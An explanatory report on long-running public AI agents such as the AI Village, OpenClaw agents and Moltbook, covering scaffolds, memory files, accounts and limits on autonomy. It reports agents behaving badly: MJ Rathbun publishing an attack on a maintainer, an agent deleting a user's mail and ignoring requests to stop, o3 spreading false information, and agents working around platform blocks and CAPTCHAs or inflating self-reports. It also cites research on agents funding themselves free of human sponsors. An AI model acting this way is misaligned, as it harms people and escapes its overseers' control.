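# Long-running autonomous AI agents in public: accounts, books, rankings, and the limits of their autonomy

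## What these agents are, and the main public cases

A long-running autonomous AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on a computer and the internet for weeks or months with little human input. Since April 2025, some of these agents have worked in public. They send email, post on social networks under their own names, publish code, and sell guides they wrote. Anyone can see much of what they produce.

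A language model by itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when someone places it in a program that carries out actions for it, one after another, towards a goal. The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, supplies its tools, standing instructions, memory and schedule. The *operator* is the person or group who sets the agent up, pays for it and can stop it.

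The AI Village, an experiment in which a group of agents share a chat room, is a clear example of how these agents work. According to its FAQ, the project's server sends a model a prompt that describes its situation and lists its tools. The model answers in a fixed format that picks one tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group. The server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt containing it. The cycle then repeats, and no step needs a person.

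A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A few hours of clicks and messages would fill it, so the agent saves notes to a file and starts a new session from them. Personal agents mostly rely on a *scheduled wake-up*, a timer that starts each session without a request from anybody. In OpenClaw, the open-source software behind most of the agents that individuals run in public, this timer is called a heartbeat. It fires about every thirty minutes, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. At each heartbeat, the agent can check its email, do maintenance or write to someone who hasn't contacted it.

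People tend to credit or blame the model for what the model and scaffold did together. To test roughly how much the scaffold matters, the Village's staff ran a second copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies, though this is only an impression of one model in two general-purpose scaffolds. The staff expect a scaffold built for one particular job, such as playing Pokémon, to make a model dramatically better at that job. A poor fit between model and scaffold can also make a model unusable. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that the project retired xAI's Grok 4 because it could not work out the format for calling tools.

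### From one research project to OpenClaw and Moltbook

The AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, opened the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents running two hours each weekday. It reasoned that standard tests measure narrow skills in controlled settings, not what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and a vague goal. Each agent gets its own Linux computer, a Google account, a GitHub account for storing code, and a place in the group chat. By December 2025 the staff had set 16 goals for 19 models. With people helping in the chat, the early agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park.

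According to Tekofsky, the project grew from seven agents running three hours a day in July to September 2025 to ten agents running four to five hours a day in October to December. A little over a year after the Village opened, Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day (*What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). That is 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight at the start. The staff add each leading company's new model as it comes out and usually split the chat into two rooms, so that the strongest models work apart from the older ones. When the Village had more than 15 agents, computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month.

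OpenClaw made a comparable arrangement possible on a home computer. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had spent 13 years building a company that formatted PDFs. He built the new tool in one hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). The software was released in November 2025 and was previously named ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security (2026). It runs on the user's own machine, takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and can manage an inbox, run programs and browse the web. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do these things too, but OpenClaw also acts without waiting for a command. The agent's personality and operating rules are stored in plain text files that it can edit. A hobbyist with a spare computer and some money for model use could now keep an agent running that would have required a research team a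 year earlier.

In January 2026 the developer Matt Schlicht told an agent running on OpenClaw to build Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where the posting accounts are meant to belong to AI agents. Schlicht says he did not write any of the code. Less than a week later the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents and more than 100,000 messages, according to Krebs on Security. If the message count is roughly right, the great majority of those accounts had posted nothing, and it is unclear how many of the posts came from agents acting on their own. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes agents posting there every few hours about automation tricks, security vulnerabilities and consciousness.

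### The main cases

Apart from the Village and Moltbook, the cases are single agents with single operators. Bob Renze is an OpenClaw agent that publishes on DEV Community, a site for programmers. Its post *When My AI Agent Makes a Mistake, Whose Fault Is It?* names its operator only as "Serene". The agent also built AgentFolio, a ranking of 27 AI agents, and discloses in *AgentFolio* (bobrenze, 2026) that it placed itself third. Felix is an OpenClaw agent that Nat Eliason made "CEO" of a company, according to The Next New Thing. Meridian, according to its website, is the project of Joel Kometz, a visual artist in Calgary.

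In February 2026, the AI agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) linked the GitHub account behind the code to OpenClaw. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

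| Case | Operator | Start | Accounts | Main output | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | AI Digest | 1 April 2025 | Google and GitHub for every agent; X and Substack for some | Websites, events, fundraising | Public logs; staff reports |
| Bob Renze | "Serene" | February 2026, by its own posts | X, Moltbook, GitHub, DEV Community | Blog posts, AgentFolio | Self-report; public code |
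| Felix | Nat Eliason | About the start of February 2026 | X, Stripe (card payments), bank | A $29 guide, the Claw Mart marketplace | Operator's account; partly checked revenue |
| Meridian | Joel Kometz | 18 February 2026, by its own site | Email, DEV Community, Hashnode, Patreon, Ko-fi | Poems, journals, games, an e-book | Self-report; public works |
| MJ Rathbun | Anonymous | By February 2026 | GitHub, a blog | Code contributions, blog posts | Public record; operator's account |
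| Moltbook's agents | Many people | January 2026 | Moltbook | Posts and comments | Public posts of uncertain authorship |

The Village has the strongest evidence, because it offers researchers more than a year of full transcripts. Tekofsky still calls its events existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. MJ Rathbun left a public trail on GitHub, and Shambaugh examined the agent's activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Felix's start date comes from *Full Tutorial*, where Yang (2026) wrote on 22 February that Eliason had given the agent $1,000 three weeks earlier. For Felix's later income, the unsigned site OpenClaw Report points to verification through the service TrustMRR.

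Self-reports are much weaker, as the start dates alone show. *What I learned running autonomous Twitter engagement* (Renze, 2026) gives February 2026 as the month Bob began running. Renze's *What 100 Days of Autonomous Operation Actually Looks Like* says Bob has been live for 100 days, but on the agent's profile it appears below a post Renze published on 26 April, at most 85 days after the beginning of February. Further down the same list is a Renze post with "6 Months of Production Failures" in its title.

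Meridian's dates also conflict. Its website gives 18 February 2026 as the date it first started, but Meridian wrote in an article that it had been running since 2024. The website also describes a wake-up every five minutes and a total of more than 7,400 cycles in 66 days. Five-minute cycles without a break would have produced about 19,000. Anyone can open the poems and games, but a date or count that only the agent supplies needs checking before it is used to support an argument.

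### What "long-running" can mean

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "long-running agent". One is an agent that works through a single long task with many dependent steps, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Success depends mostly on the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this ability by estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time. Osmani says that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding by a Claude Sonnet model in internal tests.

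A program can also run for days by calling the model thousands of times, each time for a fairly short job. The length of such a run depends mainly on the scaffold, which can be simple. One popular version, the Ralph loop, is a script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, calls the agent, runs some tests, writes the result to a file and goes back to the list. Each call starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the list and the file carry progress from one call to the next.

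An agent can also have a persistent identity, meaning a name, a memory and a set of accounts that outlast any particular task. The public cases are long-running mostly in this sense. The Village's agents are switched off for about three quarters of the week, and their goal changes every one to three weeks, but each agent keeps its memory from one goal to the next. Bob's "100 days" post reports 298 completed tasks in 5.3 hours, or roughly one a minute for Bob and the other agents in its "crew" combined. Even if both figures were right, they would not be evidence that Bob could finish a task that takes a week.

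An agent can also keep one name while running on several models. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between models, according to The Decoder, so a claim about how "MJ Rathbun" behaves may describe more than one system. The Village keeps one agent for each model, which makes behaviour easier to trace, but Tekofsky warns that an agent's habits may still come from its accumulated memory. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged so many supposed interface errors that it came to treat its own misclicks as bugs.

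### Four questions instead of "autonomy"

The word "autonomous" is no more precise. Bankless called its 2026 interview about Felix's business *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw*, but Felix's lines in Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason's OpenClaw earned $177,417* refer to Eliason as "my human co-founder". It is more useful to ask who chooses the goal, who holds the passwords and the money, how often a person intervenes, and who can stop the agent. The same agent can be autonomous in some of these respects and not in others.

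People usually set the agents' goals, at least in outline. The Village's staff post a goal in the chat, usually on Mondays, though they regularly give the agents a week to pursue goals of their own choosing. Felix's mission from the start was to make a million dollars. As part of that mission, Eliason asked for a product that Felix could make entirely on its own and put up for sale, without specifying what it should be. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software.

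People also give the agents their initial access. The Village's staff create a Google account for each new agent, and some agents have then used it to sign up for other services. According to OpenClaw Report, Eliason gave Felix an X account, a Stripe account and a bank account. Felix's recorded financial access is far greater than that of the other agents, but a person set its goal.

Counts of human interventions depend heavily on what they include. When the Village ran for 20 hours a week, its staff typically sent one message to open a goal and one to four more to steer the agents. They also decide on each request to contact a stranger, which that count excludes. Bob's "100 days" post reports a single "human escalation" in 30 days. But Serene reviews the agent's summaries and reverses work that looks wrong, and by Bob's account the agent needs explicit approval before it emails outsiders,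 spends money or deletes production resources. If an intervention is any human act that changes what the agent does, the count should include every approval and reversal, and could be much higher than one.

An agent's operator can normally stop it. The Village's staff, for example, removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spent months spreading false information to the other agents. The company behind a model can also stop an agent by shutting the model down, as has happened to some Village agents. Outsiders who want an agent stopped need to know whom to ask. When MJ Rathbun's attack appeared, Shambaugh was dealing with an agent "of unknown ownership" and had no known operator to contact.

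## How an agent keeps going for months

An agent that runs for months works in short sessions. In each one, the scaffold has to give the model its identity and an account of what it was doing, and get it to save a record before the session ends. Many of the ways long-running agents stall or go wrong start in one of these steps.

### One cycle, step by step

A personal agent's cycle starts with a timer. OpenClaw's timer, called the heartbeat, fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users who log in through Anthropic. Each time, the software sends the model a standing prompt, which the operator can replace with a more specific one. The model either raises an alert or replies with a fixed code meaning nothing needs attention. OpenClaw removes the code and discards the rest of the reply if it is no longer than 300 characters. An agent on the default setting can therefore run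 48 times a day without its operator seeing a message.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes two kinds of timer in Hermes Agent, a comparable program. A heartbeat adds its prompt to the existing conversation as an ordinary user message, so the model can still read the earlier discussion. A scheduled job starts a new session each time, so the agent has to get its history from files.

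The AI Village's server prompts each agent again as soon as it finishes an action, so the agents need no timer during working hours. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each prompt describes the situation and tools and includes a reminder of the current goal, the agent's memory file, the latest chat messages, and the agent's recent actions with the reasoning it wrote at the time.

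A memory file can be mundane. The one on AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page, dated 20 November 2026, starts with the date and current projects, then lists the agent's name, email address, working hours (9 to 5 Pacific time on weekdays) and Google account.

After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to "consolidate". The agent writes down whatever it wants to keep, the server adds this note to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins with the detailed record of those 40 actions mostly gone. Once the file passes a maximum length, the agent must shorten it by rewriting the whole file. The staff set a minimum length so that one careless rewrite can't erase nearly everything. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary of one day's events that a Claude model wrote and that may contain errors, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its file from about 13,500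 characters to about 4,000 in May 2026. The scaffold rejected the rewrite because it must keep at least 7,500 characters.

The agent Bob Renze uses several files to carry its memory between sessions. In *AI Agent Context Window Management*, a post from March 2026, Renze says it has about 15 minutes of usable conversation history. MEMORY.md and a set of daily notes record who Bob is and what matters, for each new session to read. CURRENT_TASK.md lists the task's status, anything blocking it, and the next action, so the next session can take over. During longer jobs, Bob also saves its findings every 10 to 15 minutes in files with names like hypothesis.md and next_steps.md.

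With separate files, Bob can update its task notes constantly without touching the file that holds its identity. In the Village, both are in one text, so whenever the agent has to shorten it, keeping more of one leaves less room for the other. But a handoff file is also a single point of failure. In another post, Renze describes a session that read a checkpoint file after an earlier summarising step had cut it short. The session found no pending tasks and ended, and the scheduler recorded a success. These are Bob's own accounts, and its figures are hard to reconcile. It reported seven scheduled jobs on 22 March and 47 on 2 April.

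### Idling, and an experiment without a task

Even with a working timer and a good memory file, an agent may do very little. Chat models end their turn when they have answered, and an open-ended goal doesn't specify a next step. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggling through short sessions with technical problems in the Village. Each time, it promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually added an automatic message that reminds an agent when it is idling.

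In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an agent no task or score. The MIT researchers put 13 copies of the agent, named Eko, each alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. Each copy was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. A personality file described Eko as curious and easily bored, and two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge, carried its experience forward.

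Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space, but after a few hours the agents still grew less active and often fell into idling loops. So the researchers restarted every session and reset the island once an hour. Five minutes before each restart, each agent received an automatic message to update its memory. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received another: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

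Under this setup the agents built towers, climbed platforms, bowled the rock at cubes and ran small physics experiments. Agent 12 laid out a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. At the start of a session it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that wasn't on it, so the variety depended partly on the memory file. Some agents also paused and answered one automatic message after another with a single full stop, which the paper labels "resting".

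Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four one-hour tasks and comparing them with 13 fresh copies whose memory files were empty. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the fresh ones. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the fresh ones averaged 3.5. The groups scored about the same at building a single tall tower.

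The model's weights were identical in both groups, so any advantage had to come from the files. The researchers checked this by deleting specific notes. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. Without its notes on that trick, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks did not change. Six agents had also found that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed.

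The task scores and the deletions are stronger evidence than the paper's claim that the agents were playing, because they don't rely on a language model's judgement. For the claim about play, a language model scored the transcripts against examples of human play, and Claude Opus 4.7 itself sorted the agents' activities into categories.

### What "self-directed" leaves out

Nobody told an Eko agent to bowl or to draw a sailboat, and the automatic reply contained no task, so in that sense the agents chose their own activities. But they did not choose to keep going, because an agent could not end its run. The closest it could come to stopping was to reply with a full stop.

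Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the personality file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This counts in favour of the agents' independence, since an agent whose instructions describe it as curious may simply act the part. But the other settings, including the automatic replies and hourly restarts, stayed the same. The paper reports no 30-hour run without those replies and restarts, and the early idling suggests that such a run would have been much duller.

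The scaffold kept all the agents running, but what they did depended heavily on the model, so prompting alone doesn't explain the variety either. With the same prompts and restarts, five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took up a much narrower range of activities. Those on GPT-5.5 spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did.

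The Village has the same ambiguity in a real setting. On the day of the memory goal, Gemini 3.5 Flash received four automatic nudges for "repeated idling", according to AI Digest. The agent had been watching the chat for the announcement of the next goal, which never came. The staff count only the steering messages that people send, so their count would leave out all four nudges. No person intervenes when an automatic nudge is sent, but a person decided in advance that the agent should not stop.

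The nudging system also treats an agent that has finished the same as one that has given up. Waiting for the next goal may be sensible when the current one is done, so a message to carry on encourages the agent to invent work. By November, Gemini 3.5 Flash's memory file contained a line about working continuously until 5 p.m. each day. The page doesn't show whether the nudges led to that line. If they did, the agent now gives itself the instruction, and a reader could easily mistake it for the agent's own resolve.

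It is therefore fair to call an Eko agent "self-directed" in how it picked its next activity, but misleading to say the same of how it lasted 30 hours. When an owner advertises that an agent runs autonomously for weeks, the claim is hard to judge without knowing what happens when the model ends its turn.

### Forgetting, and remembering without the doubt

Every restart relies on a summary, and summaries fail in two ways. The simpler failure is omission. Binksmith says a Village agent will sometimes omit its Twitter account from its memory and never tweet again. Renze reports spending 20 minutes rediscovering something it had known three hours earlier.

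Forgetting is more serious when an agent loses an instruction that limits what it may do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the conversation, and the summary left out the instruction, according to Yue's account on Willison's blog (2026). The agent began clearing out old mail and ignored repeated requests to stop. The earlier test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never triggers a summary.

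The other failure is harder to notice. The agent remembers the conclusion but not how uncertain it was. Take an invented agent that looks after an online shop, where customers are getting an error at the checkout. Over three summaries, its notes might run like this:

1. "Checkout error: changed the payment setting. Probably fixed, not tested."
2. "Checkout error probably fixed (payment setting)."
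3. "Checkout error fixed."

The agent doesn't lie at any of these steps. To save space, the second summary leaves out that no test was run, and the third drops "probably", which no longer has a reason attached to it. When a customer complains a week later, the agent reads "fixed" and tells the customer to try another browser. In the first session it could have checked its recent actions and seen that it never ran a test, but now it has only the word "fixed" to go on.

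Kozobarich describes the same pattern in the Village. Within a session, agents often catch a mismatch by checking their action logs, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left. Other agents in a group then build on that conclusion, which is how a charity's polite rejection could turn into a claimed endorsement.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested this loss of doubt. Its experiments used memory software that extracts "facts" from conversations and stores them. The software turned a casual, hedged remark about somebody being an administrator into a confident, dated statement, and the agent then granted that person access without authorisation. In multi-step tasks, one wrong memory carried through to the end on all five models. When the stored note kept the hedge, as in "Alice is probably an admin", the reported rates of acting on it ranged from 0 to 40%. When the note said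 "recorded but never verified", they were 0 or 1%. Storing the doubt along with the claim can therefore prevent much of the damage, though "probably" is not enough for every model.

Rewriting can also damage notes that were correct and certain. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved a set of abstract visual puzzles perfectly without memory, but failed on 46% of them when using notes it had made from the correct solutions. When the model updated its notes after every puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it processed all the solutions in one update, accuracy stayed at the ceiling even after 50 rounds. The result favours the Village's habit of adding to the file and rewriting it only when it gets too long, although an agent's diary differs from notes on puzzles.

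The island experiment shows how long a bad note can last. Every Eko agent's memory template included instructions to mark uncertainty and label each entry as verified or a hypothesis. But Agent 12 labelled as "verified" the claim that a jump lifts it only about two centimetres, then advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours, while eight other agents reached the highest point on the island. Agent 7's file contained the false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. When Cloos and colleagues deleted that claim, the agent's towers got significantly taller.

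In these two cases the original note expressed no doubt, so keeping every word of it would not have helped, but another attempt would have. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. Agent 12's note was worse than an ordinary error because it included advice against the one test that could have corrected it.

### Archives that agents do not read

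The Village's agents keep losing things and, as one might expect, write more down. Kozobarich found them producing onboarding guides that nobody shows to newcomers, histories that nobody reads, and lists of lessons that they later relearn. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reworked them.

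The cycle explains much of this. The consolidation prompt triggers writing at fixed points, but no step makes the agent read anything except the memory file. A guide stored on GitHub has no effect until the model opens it, which is unlikely unless the prompt contains some reminder of it. An agent that has forgotten a lesson has usually also forgotten that it wrote the lesson down. The Village's history search tool lets an agent query another model about past dates, but here too the agent must first realise that something is missing.

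In May 2026 the staff gave the agents a day to improve their memories and warned them that they would have to remember to use whatever they built. Many of them moved most of their notes to GitHub and kept a short file that pointed there. AI Digest reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank its memory by 95% this way. This leaves more room in the prompt, but an agent must now decide to fetch a note before it can use it.

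Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that it had sent duplicate feedback to other agents even though its memory contained a rule to check for duplicates, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded with a script that blocks duplicates by making the agent fill in four fields before sending a message. This is better than a rule in a list because the check happens when the agent is about to send the message. But using the script was optional, and only the staff could have made it compulsory, because the agents could not change their scaffold. According to the day's summary, the agents spent enormous effort on building memory systems instead of using them. The summary includes no measurement of whether their later work improved.

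Eko's scaffold avoids the problem by loading the whole knowledge file into every session, along with a one-line summary of each past event, so the agent can't skip them. This can't continue indefinitely, because both files grew steadily over the 30 hours and the agents rarely deleted anything.

### Springdrift: keeping the original record

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that tries to avoid the trade-off between a short memory and a complete one by keeping everything and building a fresh summary for each prompt. Its ten memory stores are append-only, so in normal operation the software adds entries but never changes or deletes old ones. To find the current state of a task, it replays the entries in order.

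Before each cycle, a component called the Curator assembles a briefing of up to 8,000 characters. Each part has a priority from 1 to 10, and when space runs out the Curator cuts the least important parts first. It never cuts the agent's identity or the "sensorium", Brady's name for a block of status information that gives the time, overdue jobs, the recent success rate and the condition of any helper agents. The software generates this block from live data, so the agent doesn't have to decide to check.

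After each cycle, one call to a model writes a plain account of what worked and what failed, and another turns that account into structured records. If the second call fails, the plain account stays in the logs. Stored facts also carry a confidence value, which falls with age:

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here c₀ is the confidence when the fact was recorded, t is the fact's age, and h is the half-life, which is 30 days by default. With that default, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after 30 days and to about 0.23 after 60.

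Lowering confidence over time handles stale facts better than doubtful ones. A carefully tested fact and a wild guess lose confidence at the same rate, so only their starting values separate them, and *Manufactured Confidence* found overconfidence at the moment facts are recorded. Springdrift also settles conflicts between facts by keeping the one with the higher confidence, so it could keep a confident mistake over a cautious correction.

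The logs are the more convincing part of the design. They record every model call, tool call and handover to a helper agent, each linked to the cycle that caused it. Brady reconstructs one 56-second cycle, with six model calls and five tool calls, from the logs alone. In the online shop case, an operator could trace "fixed" back to the session that first wrote "probably fixed, not tested" and see that no test ever ran.

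Brady ran the system for 23 days, 19 of them operating days. It recovered from 714 model timeouts without manual repair, and the agent used its own records to diagnose faults in its software. The trial involved one agent and one operator, and Brady did not switch off individual parts to see which mattered. The trial was also shorter than one confidence half-life, so a fact from the first day still had 59% of its original confidence at the end. The logs reached 24,035 entries, about 1,265 per operating day. Few operators will read that much, so the logs are most useful when someone already suspects a particular decision.

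## Accounts and passwords: what agents run and what people set up for them

An agent needs accounts to post, sell or send email, and companies designed most of these accounts for people. Someone has to sign up, pass any test that they are human, store a password or key, and renew it when it expires. Agents can now do much of this work, but in most of the public cases a person still did at least one step, usually one that involved identity or money.

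### Opening the account

In *Clankers with claws*, David Heinemeier Hansson (2026), co-owner of the software company 37signals, describes an OpenClaw agent called Kef that signed up for accounts almost entirely by itself. He gave Kef a separate virtual machine and no special connections to any service. Kef's first task was to join Fizzy, a tool for sharing boards of cards, through an invitation link. When the form required an email address, Kef asked what to do, and Hansson told it to open an account at hey.com. It did so on the first attempt and then finished joining Fizzy.

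Next, Hansson invited Kef to Basecamp, a workplace service, as he would any other user. Kef received the invitation in its new inbox, followed the instructions, and greeted everyone in the project's chat room. Kef ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but most of the test also worked, more slowly, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

The agent filled in every form, while a person chose the email provider and sent both invitations. HEY and Basecamp are both 37signals products, and Hansson mentions no phone check or CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). Kef's success is good evidence that an agent can use sign-up pages written for people, but much weaker evidence that it can sign up for services that try to keep programs out.

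Tally, an agent with $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue, started with more help. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a person set up its accounts, gave it a prepaid card and stepped back. Tally describes this help as the "bank-side things an AI legally can't do", so it is unclear who opened the X and Bluesky accounts it posts from.

Moltbook is easier for an agent to use, because it posts through an API, a channel for programs, rather than a button on the page. One agent there admitted to registering a second account after forgetting its first, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. It blamed the compression of its memory, which it found "embarrassing". We have only the agent's word for this, but it is plausible given the memory failures of other agents. Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations may therefore overstate the number of agents,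 since one agent can register several accounts.

### Proving that there is a person

An account that passes sign-up may be checked again later. When X detects activity that looks automated, it asks the user for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans a version in which the user waves a hand at the camera.

Reddit announced a similar policy on 25 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Social Media Today reported that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, named web agents among the accounts that Reddit may ask to confirm that a person is behind them. The checks use methods on the user's own device, such as Face ID and passkeys, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Huffman expects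 these requests to be rare.

An agent's operator can presumably pass a face or fingerprint check in a few seconds and let the agent carry on posting. A selfie proves only that a person is available to the account at that moment, not that a person writes the posts. The check is a small nuisance for somebody with one agent, but it could be a serious burden for somebody with thousands of accounts.

A person may also need to help when an account is locked. An outside support site has what appears to be a copy of X's help text, which lists verification by phone, email or reCAPTCHA. An agent with its own inbox could fetch an emailed code, but a text message normally goes to a person's phone.

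### Passwords, tokens and lockouts

For daily use, an agent can log in through a browser with a password, as a person would, or use an access token, a string of characters that a service issues to a program. With OAuth, a common system for issuing tokens, the account holder logs in once and approves the program, which can then act without the password until the token expires or the holder cancels it. The only "human escalation" in Bob's "100 days" post was a login of this kind, which Renze says "actually needed a person".

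Agents that log in through a browser can be locked out. *Grok Bot X login lock, limit not lifting*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that repeatedly submitted X's login form. X then limited logins from the agent's computer, though the user could still log in to the same account from a phone. If the report is right, X restricted the computer rather than the account, so resetting the password did not help.

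Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, blocks some agents from logging in. AltLayer's *Troubleshooting guide* advises turning it off because the agent framework Eliza does not support it. This lets the agent log in, but it also lets in anyone who steals the password.

An expired key may cause no visible failure. The service returns error 401, meaning "unauthorized", but badly written code can treat this as an empty result. Renze reports seeing agents keep running for hours after such mistakes. An agent that checks its inbox with an expired key, for example, might conclude that nobody has written.

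It is unclear why Bob had trouble logging in to X. On day 34, Renze writes, "Twitter login broke. Again." Bob spent twelve hours on code that retried the login, waited longer between attempts and handled CAPTCHAs. The repair worked, but a day later Bob decided that it didn't need Twitter and switched to email outreach. The post doesn't establish that X had locked the account, but the CAPTCHAs suggest that Bob was logging in through the website, which X forbids automated accounts to do.

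After LinkedIn blocked the crew, it moved to business forums and sites that pay bounties. When the platform PromptBase required manual updates, the crew offered its service on the agent marketplace Toku instead. Renze counts 14 such changes of platform. That total is at best rough, because Renze also says that the Twitter episode "happened five more times" and that the counting stopped after LinkedIn.

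Renze presents these moves as adaptability, and some of them may be sensible. But a block can be a platform's decision that it does not want the agent, and moving to email only avoids that decision. Bob praises the email system for needing no human credentials. Bob also says, though, that it needs Serene's approval to email outsiders, so the move would have replaced X's check with Serene's.

An agent that loses one account can still publish through others. Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent that had been writing articles, and it responded with several angry blog posts, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The agent protested that it had chosen the topics and cited verifiable sources.

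### What X and Reddit allow

X allows automated accounts but holds a person responsible for each one. The main limits in X's *Automation rules* (2026), which it updated in April, are these:

| Action | Rule for automated accounts |
|---|---|
| Original posts | Allowed for information, entertainment or novelty, but not about trending topics |
| AI-written replies | Only with X's prior written approval, to people who have opted in, and once per interaction |
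| Direct messages | Only to people who have asked for them or clearly shown that they want them |
| Likes | Banned |
| Follows | No bulk or indiscriminate following |
| Scripting the website | Banned, with possible permanent suspension |

X's developer guidance also requires bot accounts to carry an "Automated" label on their profile and state in their bio who operates them. The label publicly links the bot to the account of the person who manages it, according to X's *About automated account labels*. Under these rules, an agent cannot be the only party behind an account. Such a link would have given Shambaugh someone to contact about MJ Rathbun.

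The reply rule is the hardest for an agent trying to find an audience. On its second day, Tally began replying to people on Bluesky who were writing about problems like its own. Running Unattended describes these as a few thoughtful replies without links. On X, even polite replies to strangers who hadn't opted in would break the rules.

Reddit lets developers register permitted bots, which then carry an "[App]" label in their usernames. Reddit restricts unlabeled bots that it detects and may ban them, according to Social Media Today.

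X also deleted 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". X's position is not entirely consistent, because it has launched its own Grok bot accounts, which Hutchinson thinks may have made the bot problem worse.

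A label that operators switch on themselves will miss those who prefer to hide. In November, X began testing a system that detects and tags posts that AI may have written (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). These tags would apply to posts rather than accounts, so they could also flag people who use AI to draft their posts.

### The Social Arena

Arcada Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds AI benchmarks, has tested what agents do with X accounts. Its Social Arena began on 15 January 2026 with five agents, according to The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other*. They ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and GLM 4.7, all with the same system prompt. Every hour, each agent checked current trends and its own performance figures, researched possible content, and decided whether to post, reply, like or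 share.

In the early standings, Claude had about 86,000 cumulative views and GPT-5.2 about 83,000, with the others far behind. Grok had the most followers, with 76. Claude therefore had more than 1,100 views per follower, probably mostly from people who saw a post or reply in passing. The Decoder concluded that none of the models had gained significant organic traction. These figures cover only the start of the contest, and there seems to be no later write-up of the results.

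The agents also settled on different subjects. Grok posted about Elon Musk and space travel, Claude about sports, Gemini about technical AI topics and GPT-5.2 about animal behaviour. These choices may reflect differences between the models, or they may be due to chance. Each agent could adjust to its own engagement figures, so it might have kept to a subject because an early post about it happened to do well. Each model had only one account, and running several per model would help to separate these explanations.

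The hourly cycle also fits badly with the rules X published in April, which ban automated likes and require approval for AI-written replies. The Decoder doesn't mention any such approval. An agent that followed the rules would have had fewer ways to get noticed than the Social Arena's agents.

### Barriers to an agent that pays for itself

All of these agents depend on somebody's accounts, computer or money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what it would take for an agent to do without such a sponsor. They describe four levels:

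- **Level 1:** a person supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them.
- **Level 2:** the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host or account.
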